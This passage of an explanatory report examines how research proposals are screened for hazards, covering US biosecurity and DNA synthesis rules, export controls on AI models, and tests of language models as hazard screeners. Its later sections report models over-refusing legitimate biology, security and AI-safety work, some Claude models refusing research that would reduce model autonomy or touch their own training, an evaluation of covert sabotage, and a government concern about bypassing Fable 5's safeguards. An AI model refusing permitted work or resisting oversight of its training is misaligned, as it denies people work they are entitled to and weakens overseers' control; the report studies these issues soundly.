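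The vaccine team's laboratory plan shows why Lipsitch could imagine either extreme. A strict reviewer could argue that the team is trying to make a virus that escapes immunity, which the policy forbids. A more lenient reviewer could cite a footnote's instruction to weigh the benefits of research that contributes to medical countermeasures such as vaccines. A screening model could apply either reading consistently to thousands of proposals, but someone would first have to choose one and write it into the rubric.

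### How the policy treats AI and computation

In silico research is done entirely by computation. The policy states that such research, including building models and designing new biological agents, "is not prohibited by this policy unless it involves an entity of ...", meaning a country, institution or person that the government has listed as a risk. Export rules can also apply to in silico research with foreign involvement.

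Computational work is exempt from the ban but must still be evaluated. An institution with federal life-science funding must check all its life-science research against the policy's definitions, even projects that have no federal funding. The policy counts bioinformatics, the computational study of biological data, as life-science research. So the vaccine team must evaluate its original plan to fine-tune the protein model, and it must sign an attestation if it wants federal funding for the work.

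That evaluation would probably be short. DGOF research is research "with a biological agent", and the policy defines an agent as physical material that can cause harm, such as a microbe or a component of one. A file of protein designs isn't physical material, so the investigator could honestly attest that the project is not DGOF research. The plan to release the model openly probably wouldn't change that. An audit might later confirm that the attestation was correct without examining what other people could do with the model.

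| Project | Must the institution evaluate it under the policy? | Does the policy bar federal funding? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the protein model at a federally funded university | Yes | No |
| The same work, partly done in a listed country | Yes | Yes |
| The same work at a company with no federal funding | No | No |
| Building the designs into a live virus at the university | Yes | Yes, if it is DGOF research; if only potential DGOF, not after a favourable outside review |
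| Testing the hacking skills of AI agents | No, because it is not life-science research | No |

There is a good case for the exemption. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that AI-generated designs may not work and that someone has to make and test them to find out. A ban on computer models of dangerous agents could also prohibit much ordinary work on drugs and vaccines. If the team later plans to make one of its designs, the policy applies to that plan.

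But once the vaccine team has released its model, other people may build the designs, including some who have never applied for a federal grant and will never sign an attestation. The policy only encourages institutions without federal funding to follow similar procedures. Private work does face one set of binding rules, the Federal Select Agent Program, but it covers only certain agents and toxins. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States has no broader biosafety law with enforceable penalties. The exemption therefore makes a serious review before the model's release less likely.

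The White House plans to convene a group of agencies to monitor developments where AI and biology meet. The group could recommend changes to the policy, which the government must review at least every four years. But the group would monitor the field rather than read individual proposals, and AI can change a great deal in four years.

### DNA synthesis screening

A computer-designed virus or toxin can't hurt anyone until somebody makes it. Laboratories often order the DNA they need from specialist companies, which can refuse dangerous orders. A laboratory may also have its own benchtop synthesiser, a machine that makes DNA, so the government wants checks on those machines too.

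Screening software compares each order for synthetic genetic material with sequences of concern, stretches of genetic material linked to dangerous organisms or toxins. A close match leads to further checks on the order and the customer. *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, guidance from the health department's ASPR, recommends that suppliers verify the legitimacy of everyone who will receive such a sequence, including the end user, and that all parties keep records of the transfer. It also recommends that manufacturers of benchtop synthesis machines vet their customers and that the machines identify sequences of concern before making them.

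It makes sense to check both the sequence and the customer in a DNA order because neither is enough on its own to judge the risk. A vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus, and a customer who appears reputable may not. A screen that covers only research proposals has less information, because it can examine what applicants say they will do but can't check who will eventually use the results.

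Scientists synthesised poliovirus in 2002, and by the middle of that decade private groups had developed screening software for DNA companies to use voluntarily (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*). In 2024 the White House made the use of screened suppliers a condition of federal life-science funding. The May 2025 order then sent those rules back for revision (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*).

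The new version, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, came out on November 5, 2026. It requires recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop DNA synthesis machines only from certified suppliers, which must check customers and sequences. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement agency, will write the standards and tests. The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*.

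Experts quoted there welcomed the policy but saw gaps in it. Drew Endy of Stanford considered the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would have the money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worried that the policy exempts sequences shorter than 50 base pairs (the units of DNA) and customers without federal funding. Gronvall noted that it covers new benchtop machines but not the many older ones already in use, and that scientists can alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch.

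AI-designed proteins exposed gaps in the screening software, and developers updated their tools. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) reports a retest of four of these tools. Two reliably detected fragments as short as 50 nucleotides, and upgraded versions of the other two had improved. Horvitz still saw an urgent need for other ways to screen, because AI design methods keep changing.

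The November policy is a condition of funding, so private buyers without federal funding can still use suppliers that don't screen. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers and scientists in asking Congress to make screening mandatory, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, had already introduced a bill, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, in January, according to Machine Herald (2026), a site that publishes AI-written articles. Teran (2026), in *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, refers to the first serious bipartisan legislation to mandate screening.

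Congress had not extended screening beyond federally funded science by November, when NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* urged it to do so. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

DNA screening reaches AI work only indirectly. According to the Congressional Research Service, the November policy places duties on suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on the developers of AI design tools. The vaccine team could train and release its model without ordering any DNA. If a stranger later used the model to design something dangerous, the DNA order might be the first chance anyone had to notice.

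Most AI research involves no purchase that could be screened the way DNA orders are. A program that finds weaknesses in other software can be used as soon as it runs, without a supplier making anything physical. If reviewers miss the danger in a plan for such a program, they can't count on a later check to catch it.

### A European comparison

The EU's Horizon Europe programme would probably examine the vaccine team's model earlier, because its ethics questions on AI and misuse apply whether or not a project involves a laboratory. The programme's ethics experts could make approval conditional on safer access to the model. But their conclusions would depend on whether they understood what the model could do, and the process covers only projects that seek EU money.

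The two systems may move closer together on DNA orders. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts in the European Union, the United Kingdom and New Zealand, and suggests that American rules on market access could spread screening further without a treaty. A European company that wants to sell DNA to federally funded American laboratories will need certification under the November policy, even if its own government does not require screening.

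## When do export controls apply to an AI research project?

Export controls apply to an AI research project when it sends controlled goods, software or know-how abroad. Under US law, they also apply when the project shares controlled know-how with a foreign national inside the country. They can therefore restrict work done entirely on computers, unlike the biosecurity policy, but they rarely affect research that a team is free to publish.

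Export controls exist mainly to keep useful technology away from hostile governments, foreign armies and weapons programmes, so an export officer and a hazard reviewer can reach opposite conclusions about the same plan.

### Two sets of US rules

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover goods, software and technology that are civilian or have both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce, administers them. "Technology" here means information needed to develop, produce or use a product, such as a design or a manufacturing method.

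The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and other defence articles on the US Munitions List, along with related services and know-how ("technical data"). An AI system designed to guide a missile would probably come under the ITAR, while a protein-design model for vaccines would normally fall under the EAR.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* (15 CFR Part 734) makes every item in the United States subject to the EAR unless an exclusion applies. An item that is not on the Commerce Control List, the EAR's list of controlled items, is labelled EAR99. Most EAR99 items can go to most countries without a licence, but they may need one if the destination is under embargo or the recipient is on a blacklist.

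### What a university export officer asks

Universities employ export officers to check research for these problems. An officer typically works through four questions:

1. Is the item or technology on a control list? The officer checks the Munitions List first, because an item on it comes under the ITAR instead of the EAR, and then the Commerce Control List.
2. Who will receive it? Some foreign companies and universities are on the government's Entity List, and exporters need a licence to supply them. Federal life-science funding has its own limits on work with foreign "entities of concern".
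3. Where will it go? The same item may need a licence for China but none for Canada.
4. What will the recipient use it for? Work on missiles or on chemical or biological weapons can require a licence even for an unlisted item.

The vaccine team would struggle most with the list. The EAR's definition of technology includes the word "models", but Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the word has been there since at least 1996, long before today's AI. The officer would have to decide whether the team's unpublished methods, or the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), contain information required to produce a listed virus, and specialists could easily disagree about that.

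A university that is unsure can ask BIS for a classification or an advisory opinion, or ask the State Department whether the ITAR apply. A screening model can suggest which control list entry probably applies, but its answer has no legal force.

### Deemed exports

A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. US permanent residents do not count as foreign. Under section 734.15 of the EAR, a release can happen in conversation, in writing or when someone inspects an item and learns the technology from it, so a lab meeting or a shared folder is enough. The deemed export rule does not cover object code, the compiled form of a program that a computer runs. A foreign student can run a finished program without a deemed export taking place, but letting the student read its source code may be one.

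The ITAR have a similar rule in *22 C.F.R. § 120.50* but treat nationality more strictly. The EAR count only a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, whereas the ITAR count every citizenship the person has ever held, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*. If a doctoral student gave up Chinese citizenship to become Canadian, showing EAR-controlled technology to her is an export to Canada, but showing ITAR technical data to her is also an export to China, which is under a US arms embargo.

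### How publication takes research out of the rules

If these rules applied to all research, a university could hardly run a laboratory with foreign students. Two exclusions prevent that.

Section 734.8 excludes technology and software that arise from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. Fundamental research is work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared widely, and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. The exclusion depends on the intention to publish, so it still applies if a journal rejects the paper. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* puts "a large segment of academic research" in this category. Section 120.34 of the ITAR contains a comparable exclusion. According to Oklahoma State University's guidance, it covers both basic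 and applied research.

Section 734.7 excludes published information from the EAR, meaning technology or software that the public can get and share without restriction. Posting it on an open website counts as publication. Authors can also send a manuscript to foreign co-authors or journal editors if they intend to make it public once the journal accepts it. Some encryption software stays under the EAR even after publication, as do files that let a machine tool make a firearm.

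Neither exclusion covers everything a project does. The University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs* warns that the fundamental research exclusion does not extend to controlled equipment, research outside the United States, or collaborations with prohibited parties. The exclusion also does not cover controlled technology that someone else supplies. If a company lent the vaccine team a secret production method, the method would stay under the EAR even if the team planned to publish all its own findings.

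### The vaccine project under two contracts

Suppose the officer has studied the vaccine team's unpublished methods and concluded that they would be controlled technology if no exclusion applied. Suppose also that one of the students comes from a country to which exporting that technology requires a licence.

In the first version, a government grant pays for the work and does not restrict publication. The team will publish its methods and post the model for anyone to download. The methods come from fundamental research, so the student can read them from the first day without a licence. Once the model is online, it counts as published, so it is also outside the EAR.

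In the second version, a drug company funds the work under a contract that lets it veto any publication and keep the finished model for itself. The science is the same, but the researchers are no longer free to publish, so they lose the exclusion. The university must now either get a licence before the student sees the methods or keep her away from them. If the company later drops its restrictions, the results qualify for the exclusion again.

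| | Open release | Sponsor controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| Are the team's unpublished methods subject to the EAR? | No | Yes |
| Can the foreign student see them? | Yes | Only with a licence |
| Is the finished model subject to the EAR? | Not once it is public | Yes |
| Score for release on the sample rubric | 5, the most worrying | 0, the least worrying |

A sponsor may briefly delay a paper to protect a patent, or check it for the sponsor's own secrets, without the project losing its exclusion from export controls. According to Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, the exclusion also requires that the team has accepted no citizenship-based limits on who can join it. A university that agrees to a sponsor's request to keep foreign students off a sensitive project may therefore subject the project to the export controls it hoped to avoid.

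The last row of the table matters most for a hazard screen because export law does not restrict the openly released version, which has the more worrying score. A reviewer might reasonably ask the team to give access only to registered vaccine researchers. But under a note to section 734.8, technology or software becomes subject to the EAR once its developers decide to keep it restricted, so the team might have to check every foreign user. A team with little time or money may choose open release to avoid this work, though that is a poor reason to do so.

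### The rule on model weights

For a while, the Commerce Control List had an entry for AI model weights. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which controlled advanced chips and the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models, whose developers had not released the weights. The new entry, 4E091 (Faegre Drinker, 2025), applied to models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, far more than a university could afford.

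Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule, according to the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it was withdrawing the rule. Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reported that BIS officials were told not to enforce it.

The rule's text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, until the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it on November 19, 2026. BIS also confirmed there that it had never enforced the rule. The rescission removed entry 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so as of early December 2026 the United States has no list entry specifically for model weights. Weights that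 a developer keeps private can still fall under the general rules, so the recipient and the end use still matter.

The November rule focuses on computing power instead. It requires a licence to export advanced chips to data centres that will provide large amounts of remote computing to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. It mainly places obligations on chip exporters and data centres, so few university projects will need to do anything to comply.

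### The letter to Anthropic

The government can also control a model without putting it on a list. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which notifies one company that it needs a licence. The letter covered Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and applied to all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's employees in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone.

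Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the demonstration it had reviewed revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Two weeks later the government exempted some trusted partners, and within days it withdrew the controls altogether. Under Lutnick's notice, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, deemed exports of the models no longer needed a licence either. DW reported that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to actively look for and address security risks.

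The letter's legal basis was doubtful. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that using software remotely is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. Mayer Brown adds that Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. There is still a practical argument for controlling access, because someone who can get a hosted model to write working attack code doesn't need its weights.

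BIS still considers such letters an option. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that they did not need the interagency review that licence applications go through. He also said that AI companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", according to S&P Global (2026). A research team that depends on one hosted model would be wise to name a substitute in its proposal, because another letter could cut off access overnight.

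### The European Union's approach

The EU's dual-use regulation, Regulation 2021/821, also uses a list of goods, software and technology, and emailing listed software or technology to a recipient outside the EU counts as an export. National authorities issue the licences and can also require one for an unlisted item if it may contribute to weapons of mass destruction or to certain military uses.

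The regulation has no general equivalent of the deemed export. A researcher in Paris can usually explain a controlled method to a Chinese colleague in the same laboratory, but needs authorisation to email it to Beijing. Separate rules on technical assistance can apply to visitors from outside the EU if the assistance relates to those weapons or military uses.

The EU, like the United States, exempts information in the public domain, but its research exemption is narrower. It covers only basic scientific research, meaning work done mainly to gain new knowledge of fundamental principles rather than to achieve a specific practical aim. A team in Paris building a tool for vaccine developers would find it hard to meet that definition, even if it planned to publish everything. It would therefore have to check any controlled methods before sending them to a partner outside the EU.

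The European Commission issued non-binding guidance for research organisations in 2021, as Recommendation 2021/1700. It advises them to put named staff in charge of export compliance, train researchers, screen projects and keep records.

### Could a language model do the export check?

A language model could help with the first reading by searching a proposal for mentions of foreign partners, plans to take equipment abroad, listed organisms or limits on publication, and sending those passages to the export officer. Classifying items against a control list is much harder, because a single technical detail can decide whether an entry applies.

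A good test of a model's classifications would use items that BIS has already classified, hide the official answers from the model, and include many EAR99 items. It would count missed controlled items separately from false alarms, since only a miss could lead to an illegal export. Until a university has results from such a test for the model it plans to use, it should treat the model's classifications as suggestions.

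The test would also have to check whether the model applies the current rules. On August 17, 2026, the official text of Part 734 still contained a worldwide rule on model weights that the government had said 15 months earlier it would not enforce. A screening model that relied on that text could have stopped a project unnecessarily. A search for "artificial intelligence" could also miss the main provisions of the November rule, which refers to AI as "Super Intelligence", or SI, because a presidential order requires that term.

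### When the screen itself may be an export

Sending a proposal to a hosted language model means sending it to another company's computers. For most proposals this raises no export problem, because the research is fundamental and the team intends to publish it. But the vaccine team's contract with the drug company would remove that protection, and its methods section might contain controlled technology. If the provider's servers are abroad, uploading the proposal could be an export. If the servers are in the United States but foreign employees can read what customers submit, the upload could lead to a deemed export.

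Section 734.18 allows people to send or store unclassified technology abroad if they protect it with end-to-end encryption, meet certain security standards and do not deliberately store it in an arms-embargoed country. No third party may have the means to decrypt it. A hosted model normally has to work on the decrypted text, so this exception probably won't cover ordinary screening. One could argue that the provider is the intended recipient, not a third party, but the university would then have to ask which of the provider's employees can see the text. Providers may also keep the text for some time. Anthropic said in its June statement that it required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable to investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards.

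A university can negotiate a contract that limits where the provider stores data and who can see it, or run an open model on its own computers. It could also remove the technical details before uploading the proposal, but a hazard screen needs those details.

### What the proposal cannot settle

Much of an export decision depends on facts that don't appear in the proposal. A sponsor's right to veto publication is usually in the contract, so a model that screens only the scientific plan could wrongly conclude that the work is fundamental research. Stony Brook University's *Fundamental Research* lists contract restrictions among the factors that determine whether the fundamental research exclusion applies. The proposal may also omit the citizenship of team members, some of whom may not have been hired yet.

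Recipients are even harder to assess, because a partner can describe itself accurately and still have owners that the applicants have never heard of. In September 2025, BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to foreign companies that are at least 50% owned by listed companies, even if no single listed company owns that much. Suppose the vaccine team wants to share its restricted model with a biotechnology firm in Singapore that is 30% owned by one listed company and 25% owned by another. Together they own 55%, so the restrictions would apply to the firm even though it isn't on any list itself.

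BIS suspended this affiliates rule from November 10, 2025, and scheduled its return for November 10, 2026 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). A language model could find the Singapore firm's name in the proposal, but somebody would have to look up its owners in company records and check again if the ownership changed.

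## How well do language models recognise hazardous research?

Nobody knows what share of hazardous research plans a language model would catch. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test comparing a model's flags with experts' judgements of full plans. Google's test of its Co-Scientist system comes fairly close, but it used research goals rather than full plans.

The available evidence comes from related tasks, such as scoring the abstracts of biology papers or deciding whether to help with a risky request. In these tests the better models usually recognise openly dangerous work. Their judgements differ on less obvious cases, and some of them refuse to help with a great deal of legitimate research.

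### Knowing the facts and judging a plan

Language models know a lot about dangerous biology. One common measure is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about solving problems in laboratory work with viruses. Anthropic reported that Claude's score rose from below expert level to well above it within a year, even though the experts answered questions in their own specialities. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, outscored 94% of expert virologists on the test.

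A language model could know all the facts needed to judge a research plan and still fail to connect them. The plan for the vaccine project, for example, never mentions a weapon, so a reviewer has to infer the danger and then weigh it against the release plan and the safeguards.

*ChemGuard-MS* (2026) provides some evidence of this gap in chemistry. It tested 22 models on identifying chemical compounds and, separately, on responding to requests for practical help with them. Models that mentioned a compound's regulatory status were not reliably more cautious when someone wanted to use it. This is imperfect evidence about screening, because declining to help is different from flagging a research plan. Still, a knowledge test may be the wrong way to choose a screening model.

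### A screen of biology preprints

Sharma and colleagues published a screen of biology preprints in May 2026. They started with 52,713 papers posted on the server bioRxiv in 2024 and 2025, and a keyword filter reduced these to 2,361. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, then scored the 1,000 most recent of the remaining papers against 17 criteria. Nine criteria cover the older US categories of dual-use research of concern, three cover pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and five cover technical details that might help someone misuse the work.

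GPT-4.1 flagged 232 of the 1,000 papers. It flagged 142 on the pandemic criteria, 114 on the dual-use criteria and 53 on the technical details, including 13 on all three. If the same rate held for all 2,361 papers, people would need to review about 550, or 1% of the original total. That's roughly five papers a week over two years, which a preprint server could probably manage. The estimate is rough because the 1,000 papers were the newest, not a random sample.

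A flag in this study doesn't mean that a paper is dangerous. One flagged paper examined how a bat coronavirus enters human cells and evades their defences, which helps scientists understand how such viruses spread to people. The instructions to the model may also have made some flags more likely. They included a worked example that gave a 3 for "enhancement", enough for a flag, to a paper comparing how well several strains of H5N1 bird flu spread among hamsters. The rubric defines enhancement as deliberately making a pathogen more dangerous, and nothing in the paper's title suggests that anyone did so.

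The small workload depends on the keyword filter, which dropped more than 95% of the papers before GPT-4.1 saw them. To check the filter, the researchers scored 500 of the dropped papers, and the average score per criterion was 0.020. Across 500 papers and 17 criteria, that adds up to about 170 points, enough for as many as 56 papers to score a 3 on one criterion. The filter may therefore have dropped papers that deserved a flag, despite the low average.

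The researchers also scored 500 random papers from arXiv, a preprint server used mainly for physics, mathematics and computer science. These averaged 0.001. That is a good result for a biology screen, but it suggests that a funder who used the same rubric to screen AI research would let almost any plan through.

### Krippendorff's alpha and the gap between two models

To measure how well the three runs for each paper agreed, Sharma and colleagues used a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

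α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. Suppose two runs each flag 10 papers out of 100, and seven of those papers are the same. The runs disagree on six papers. If each run had picked its 10 papers at random, they would have disagreed on 18 on average, so alpha is 1 − 6/18, or about 0.67. The runs agreed on 94% of the papers, but most of that agreement would be expected by chance because both runs let most papers through.

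The preprint study used a version of alpha for ordered scores, in which a disagreement between 0 and 5 counts for more than one between 2 and 3. Klaus Krippendorff, who developed the statistic, recommends at least 0.80 for reliable conclusions and at least 0.67 for tentative ones. GPT-4.1's alpha ranged from 0.33 to 0.797 across the 17 criteria. Eight criteria reached 0.67, but none reached 0.80.

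The two lowest alpha values were 0.33 for ways to make or obtain a dangerous agent and 0.40 for details relevant to turning it into a weapon, both of which a biosecurity reviewer would particularly want to know about. Averaging three runs makes the final scores steadier than those from a single run, but with an alpha of 0.33, a paper near the threshold could easily get a different result the next time. The values for some other criteria are harder to interpret because the study's labels don't match. For example, criterion D4 is "altered host range" in the list of definitions but "enhanced transmissibility" in the table of alpha values.

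Alpha here measures only how consistently a model agrees with itself. The researchers also scored the keyword-selected papers with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model from 2025, which averaged 0.19 per criterion, compared with 1.16 for GPT-4.1. Over 17 criteria, that is about three points per paper from gpt-oss-120b and about 20 from GPT-4.1, out of a possible 85. Yet gpt-oss-120b was about as consistent as GPT-4.1, with an alpha of 0.67 or above on ten criteria.

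A funder that switched from GPT-4.1 to gpt-oss-120b and kept the same threshold would probably see far fewer flags, even if the proposals were just as risky. It would have to set a threshold for each model and check it again whenever the provider changed the version.

Without expert labels, nobody can tell which of the two models was more accurate or how sensitive either was. Sharma and colleagues plan to add expert labels and full texts in later work.

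### Harmful proposals in language technology

The test closest to AI research is in *Malicious Repurposing of Open Science Artefacts by Using Large Language Models* (Hashemi, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). It used 153 openly harmful research proposals, three for each of 51 papers on language technology. The papers covered topics such as text generation, fairness and information retrieval, and the proposals concerned misuses such as covert manipulation of public opinion.

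Three models from 2025 (GPT-4.1, Grok-3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) each scored every proposal from 1 to 5 on harmfulness, feasibility of misuse and technical soundness. The overall score was the average across these three criteria.

The three judges, Gemini, GPT-4.1 and Grok-3, gave similar scores for harmfulness. Gemini rated feasibility lower than the other two did, while GPT-4.1 rated soundness higher. In at least one case, GPT-4.1 scored a proposal too highly because it recorded the dataset as present when the proposal hadn't named it. Gemini and Grok-3 both identified the omission.

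Hashemi and colleagues describe the disagreement as strong, though the models' average overall scores for the same set of proposals differed by less than one point. GPT-4.1's averages were between 4.39 and 4.48, Grok-3's between 3.96 and 4.09, and Gemini's between 3.54 and 3.79. Such a difference matters most near a threshold. If a funder sent every proposal with an overall score of at least 4 to a person, GPT-4.1 would flag nearly all of these proposals, while Gemini would let at least half of them through despite having classified them as harmful. Averaging is partly to blame, as it was with the sample rubric.

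The judges' agreement on harmfulness is limited evidence that they can recognise hazardous research, because the proposals stated their harmful aims and the test included no harmless ones. A judge that gave every proposal a 5 for harmfulness without reading it would have agreed with the others almost perfectly. There were also no human ratings to show whether GPT-4.1 was too severe or Gemini too lenient.

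Ordinary applicants describe the benefits of their research, and most mean what they write, but someone with bad intentions would describe benefits too. Openly malicious proposals therefore test only whether a model notices a danger stated in the text. A model must pass this test to be useful as a screen, but it might still miss the problem with the vaccine team's open release.

### Risky and harmless requests side by side

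A better test includes harmless cases that closely resemble the risky ones. Weidener and colleagues wrote 141 requests for help with protein design, in 47 groups of three. The requests in each group described the same kind of task and differed mainly in the target protein. The "benign" request was about a human protein, the "borderline" request was about a protein from a serious pathogen, and the "dual-use" request was about a protein from a tightly regulated organism or a toxin. The researchers sent each request five times to 19 models in May 2026 and counted refusals.

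They compared the models using Youden's J, which is the refusal rate for dual-use requests minus the refusal rate for benign ones. A model that refused every dual-use request and no benign ones would score 1, and a model that refused everything or nothing would score 0. The table shows seven of the 19 models.

| Model | Refused benign requests | Refused dual-use requests | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
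| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.01 |

Newer versions were not always better. Claude Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use request, so Opus 4.7 could not refuse more of them, but it refused more than twice as many benign requests.

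Youden's J gives missed hazards and false alarms equal weight, which is wrong for a screen. Grok 4.20 has the best score but answered 18% of the dual-use requests. An organisation with enough reviewers might prefer Opus 4.6, which would send its reviewers a third of the harmless proposals but miss none of the risky ones.

These figures measure how models respond to requests for help, and a model might do better or worse at assessing a plan. The researchers told every model to be a helpful research assistant and to answer as completely as possible. When they tried other instructions on five of the models, refusal rates varied with the wording by less than seven percentage points for the two Claude models and by between 27 and 87 points for the other three. A funder that changed a few lines of its instructions could therefore get very different screening results.

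The labels are also a weak substitute for expert judgement. Weidener and colleagues assigned the risk levels by rule, mostly from official lists of organisms and toxins. One of their dual-use requests was for a protein that binds tightly to a bacterial toxin. Such a protein might treat poisoning, so an expert could reasonably consider the work safe, but the test would count a model that helped with it as having missed a hazard. The test largely measures whether a model recognises the names on a list, whereas any danger in the vaccine team's plan would come from what the team's finished model could do.

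A separate set of 15 requests was less ambiguous, because each explicitly aimed to make something more harmful and had no medical or defensive purpose. Eight of the 19 models refused at least 95% of the time. Three others, Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B, each refused only once in 75 attempts. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused 96% of the time, which suggests that it can spot danger and that its low figure in the table reflects a tendency to help with ambiguous work.

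### Legitimate research that models refuse

Over-flagging means flagging legitimate work as dangerous. Most measurements of it count refusals, which are only a rough guide to what a screening model would flag. Refusals do show which kinds of legitimate work models tend to treat as dangerous.

**Biology.** In the tests by Weidener and colleagues, four Claude models together refused 44% of the benign requests, but the rate varied widely by task. They refused 10% of requests to predict the structure of a harmless human protein and every request to make such a protein more stable. For proteins from serious pathogens, they refused 35% of requests to write analysis code and 100% of design requests. The vaccine project involves both code and design, so a model's reaction might depend on which part of the plan it read.

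Anthropic deliberately accepted a high rate of false alarms when it launched Claude Fable 5. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), it initially blocked almost all biology questions because it judged that the model could substantially help someone developing a biological weapon. A classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, passed those questions to the less capable Opus 5.

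In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the classifier with more detailed rules, and the number of biology questions it diverted fell by about 85% in the company's tests. Most of the drop was in everyday health and education questions. Fable 5 still passed questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and these would probably include the vaccine team's plan. A university that tried to screen the plan with Fable 5 might therefore get its answer from Opus 5, and should record which model answered.

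**Computer security.** *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorised competition in defending computer systems against attack. All the requests were legitimate, but three models refused 12.2% of them overall, ranging from 6.6% for the least cautious model to 19.5% for the most cautious. Requests with words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 2.72 times as often as requests that meant the same thing in milder words. A model that reacts to words in this way has much the same weakness as a keyword filter, and security researchers can hardly describe their work without those words.

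**AI safety.** Researchers who study dangerous behaviour in AI systems have to describe it and sometimes produce it deliberately. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models from 2025 would secretly sabotage safety research at a simulated AI company. It found no sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 often openly refused to help with the research. Claude Opus 4.1 refused much less, and GPT-5 showed no similar pattern.

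The two models objected most to research that would reduce a model's autonomy, for example by making it less inclined to preserve itself or report wrongdoing. They also sometimes declined to work on their own training, on the grounds that people should oversee it. A reviewer could reasonably raise that concern, but it doesn't make the research hazardous.

The refusal rates probably overstate how often the Claude models refuse in everyday work, because researchers at the UK AI Security Institute chose topics that had already provoked unusual reactions in them. But refusals also happened outside the test. Sonnet 4.5 refused to help one of the researchers format some text because the text described the test scenarios.

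In the same study, Souly and colleagues ran a small test of a language model as a screener of AI behaviour. The model read the experiment records and flagged possible sabotage in a low share of them. People checked some of the flagged records and found that all of those flags were false. In most of these cases, the model under test had given a reasonable explanation for doing the task in a less than ideal way.

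*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (November 2026) has more reassuring results for safety research. It covers five models, from the Claude Opus, GPT, Kimi, Gemini and Grok families. The researchers considered two experiments especially valuable for safety, one on emotional instability in models and one on reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored. Only Kimi ever refused or redirected these experiments, and it did so less than 1% of the time.

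Claude and Kimi refused much more often when a user said that an experiment was not for research. Claude's refusal rate rose from 15–17% to 51%, and Kimi's from 13–18% to 55%. Considering an experiment's purpose makes sense, but a screening model usually has only the applicant's description of it.

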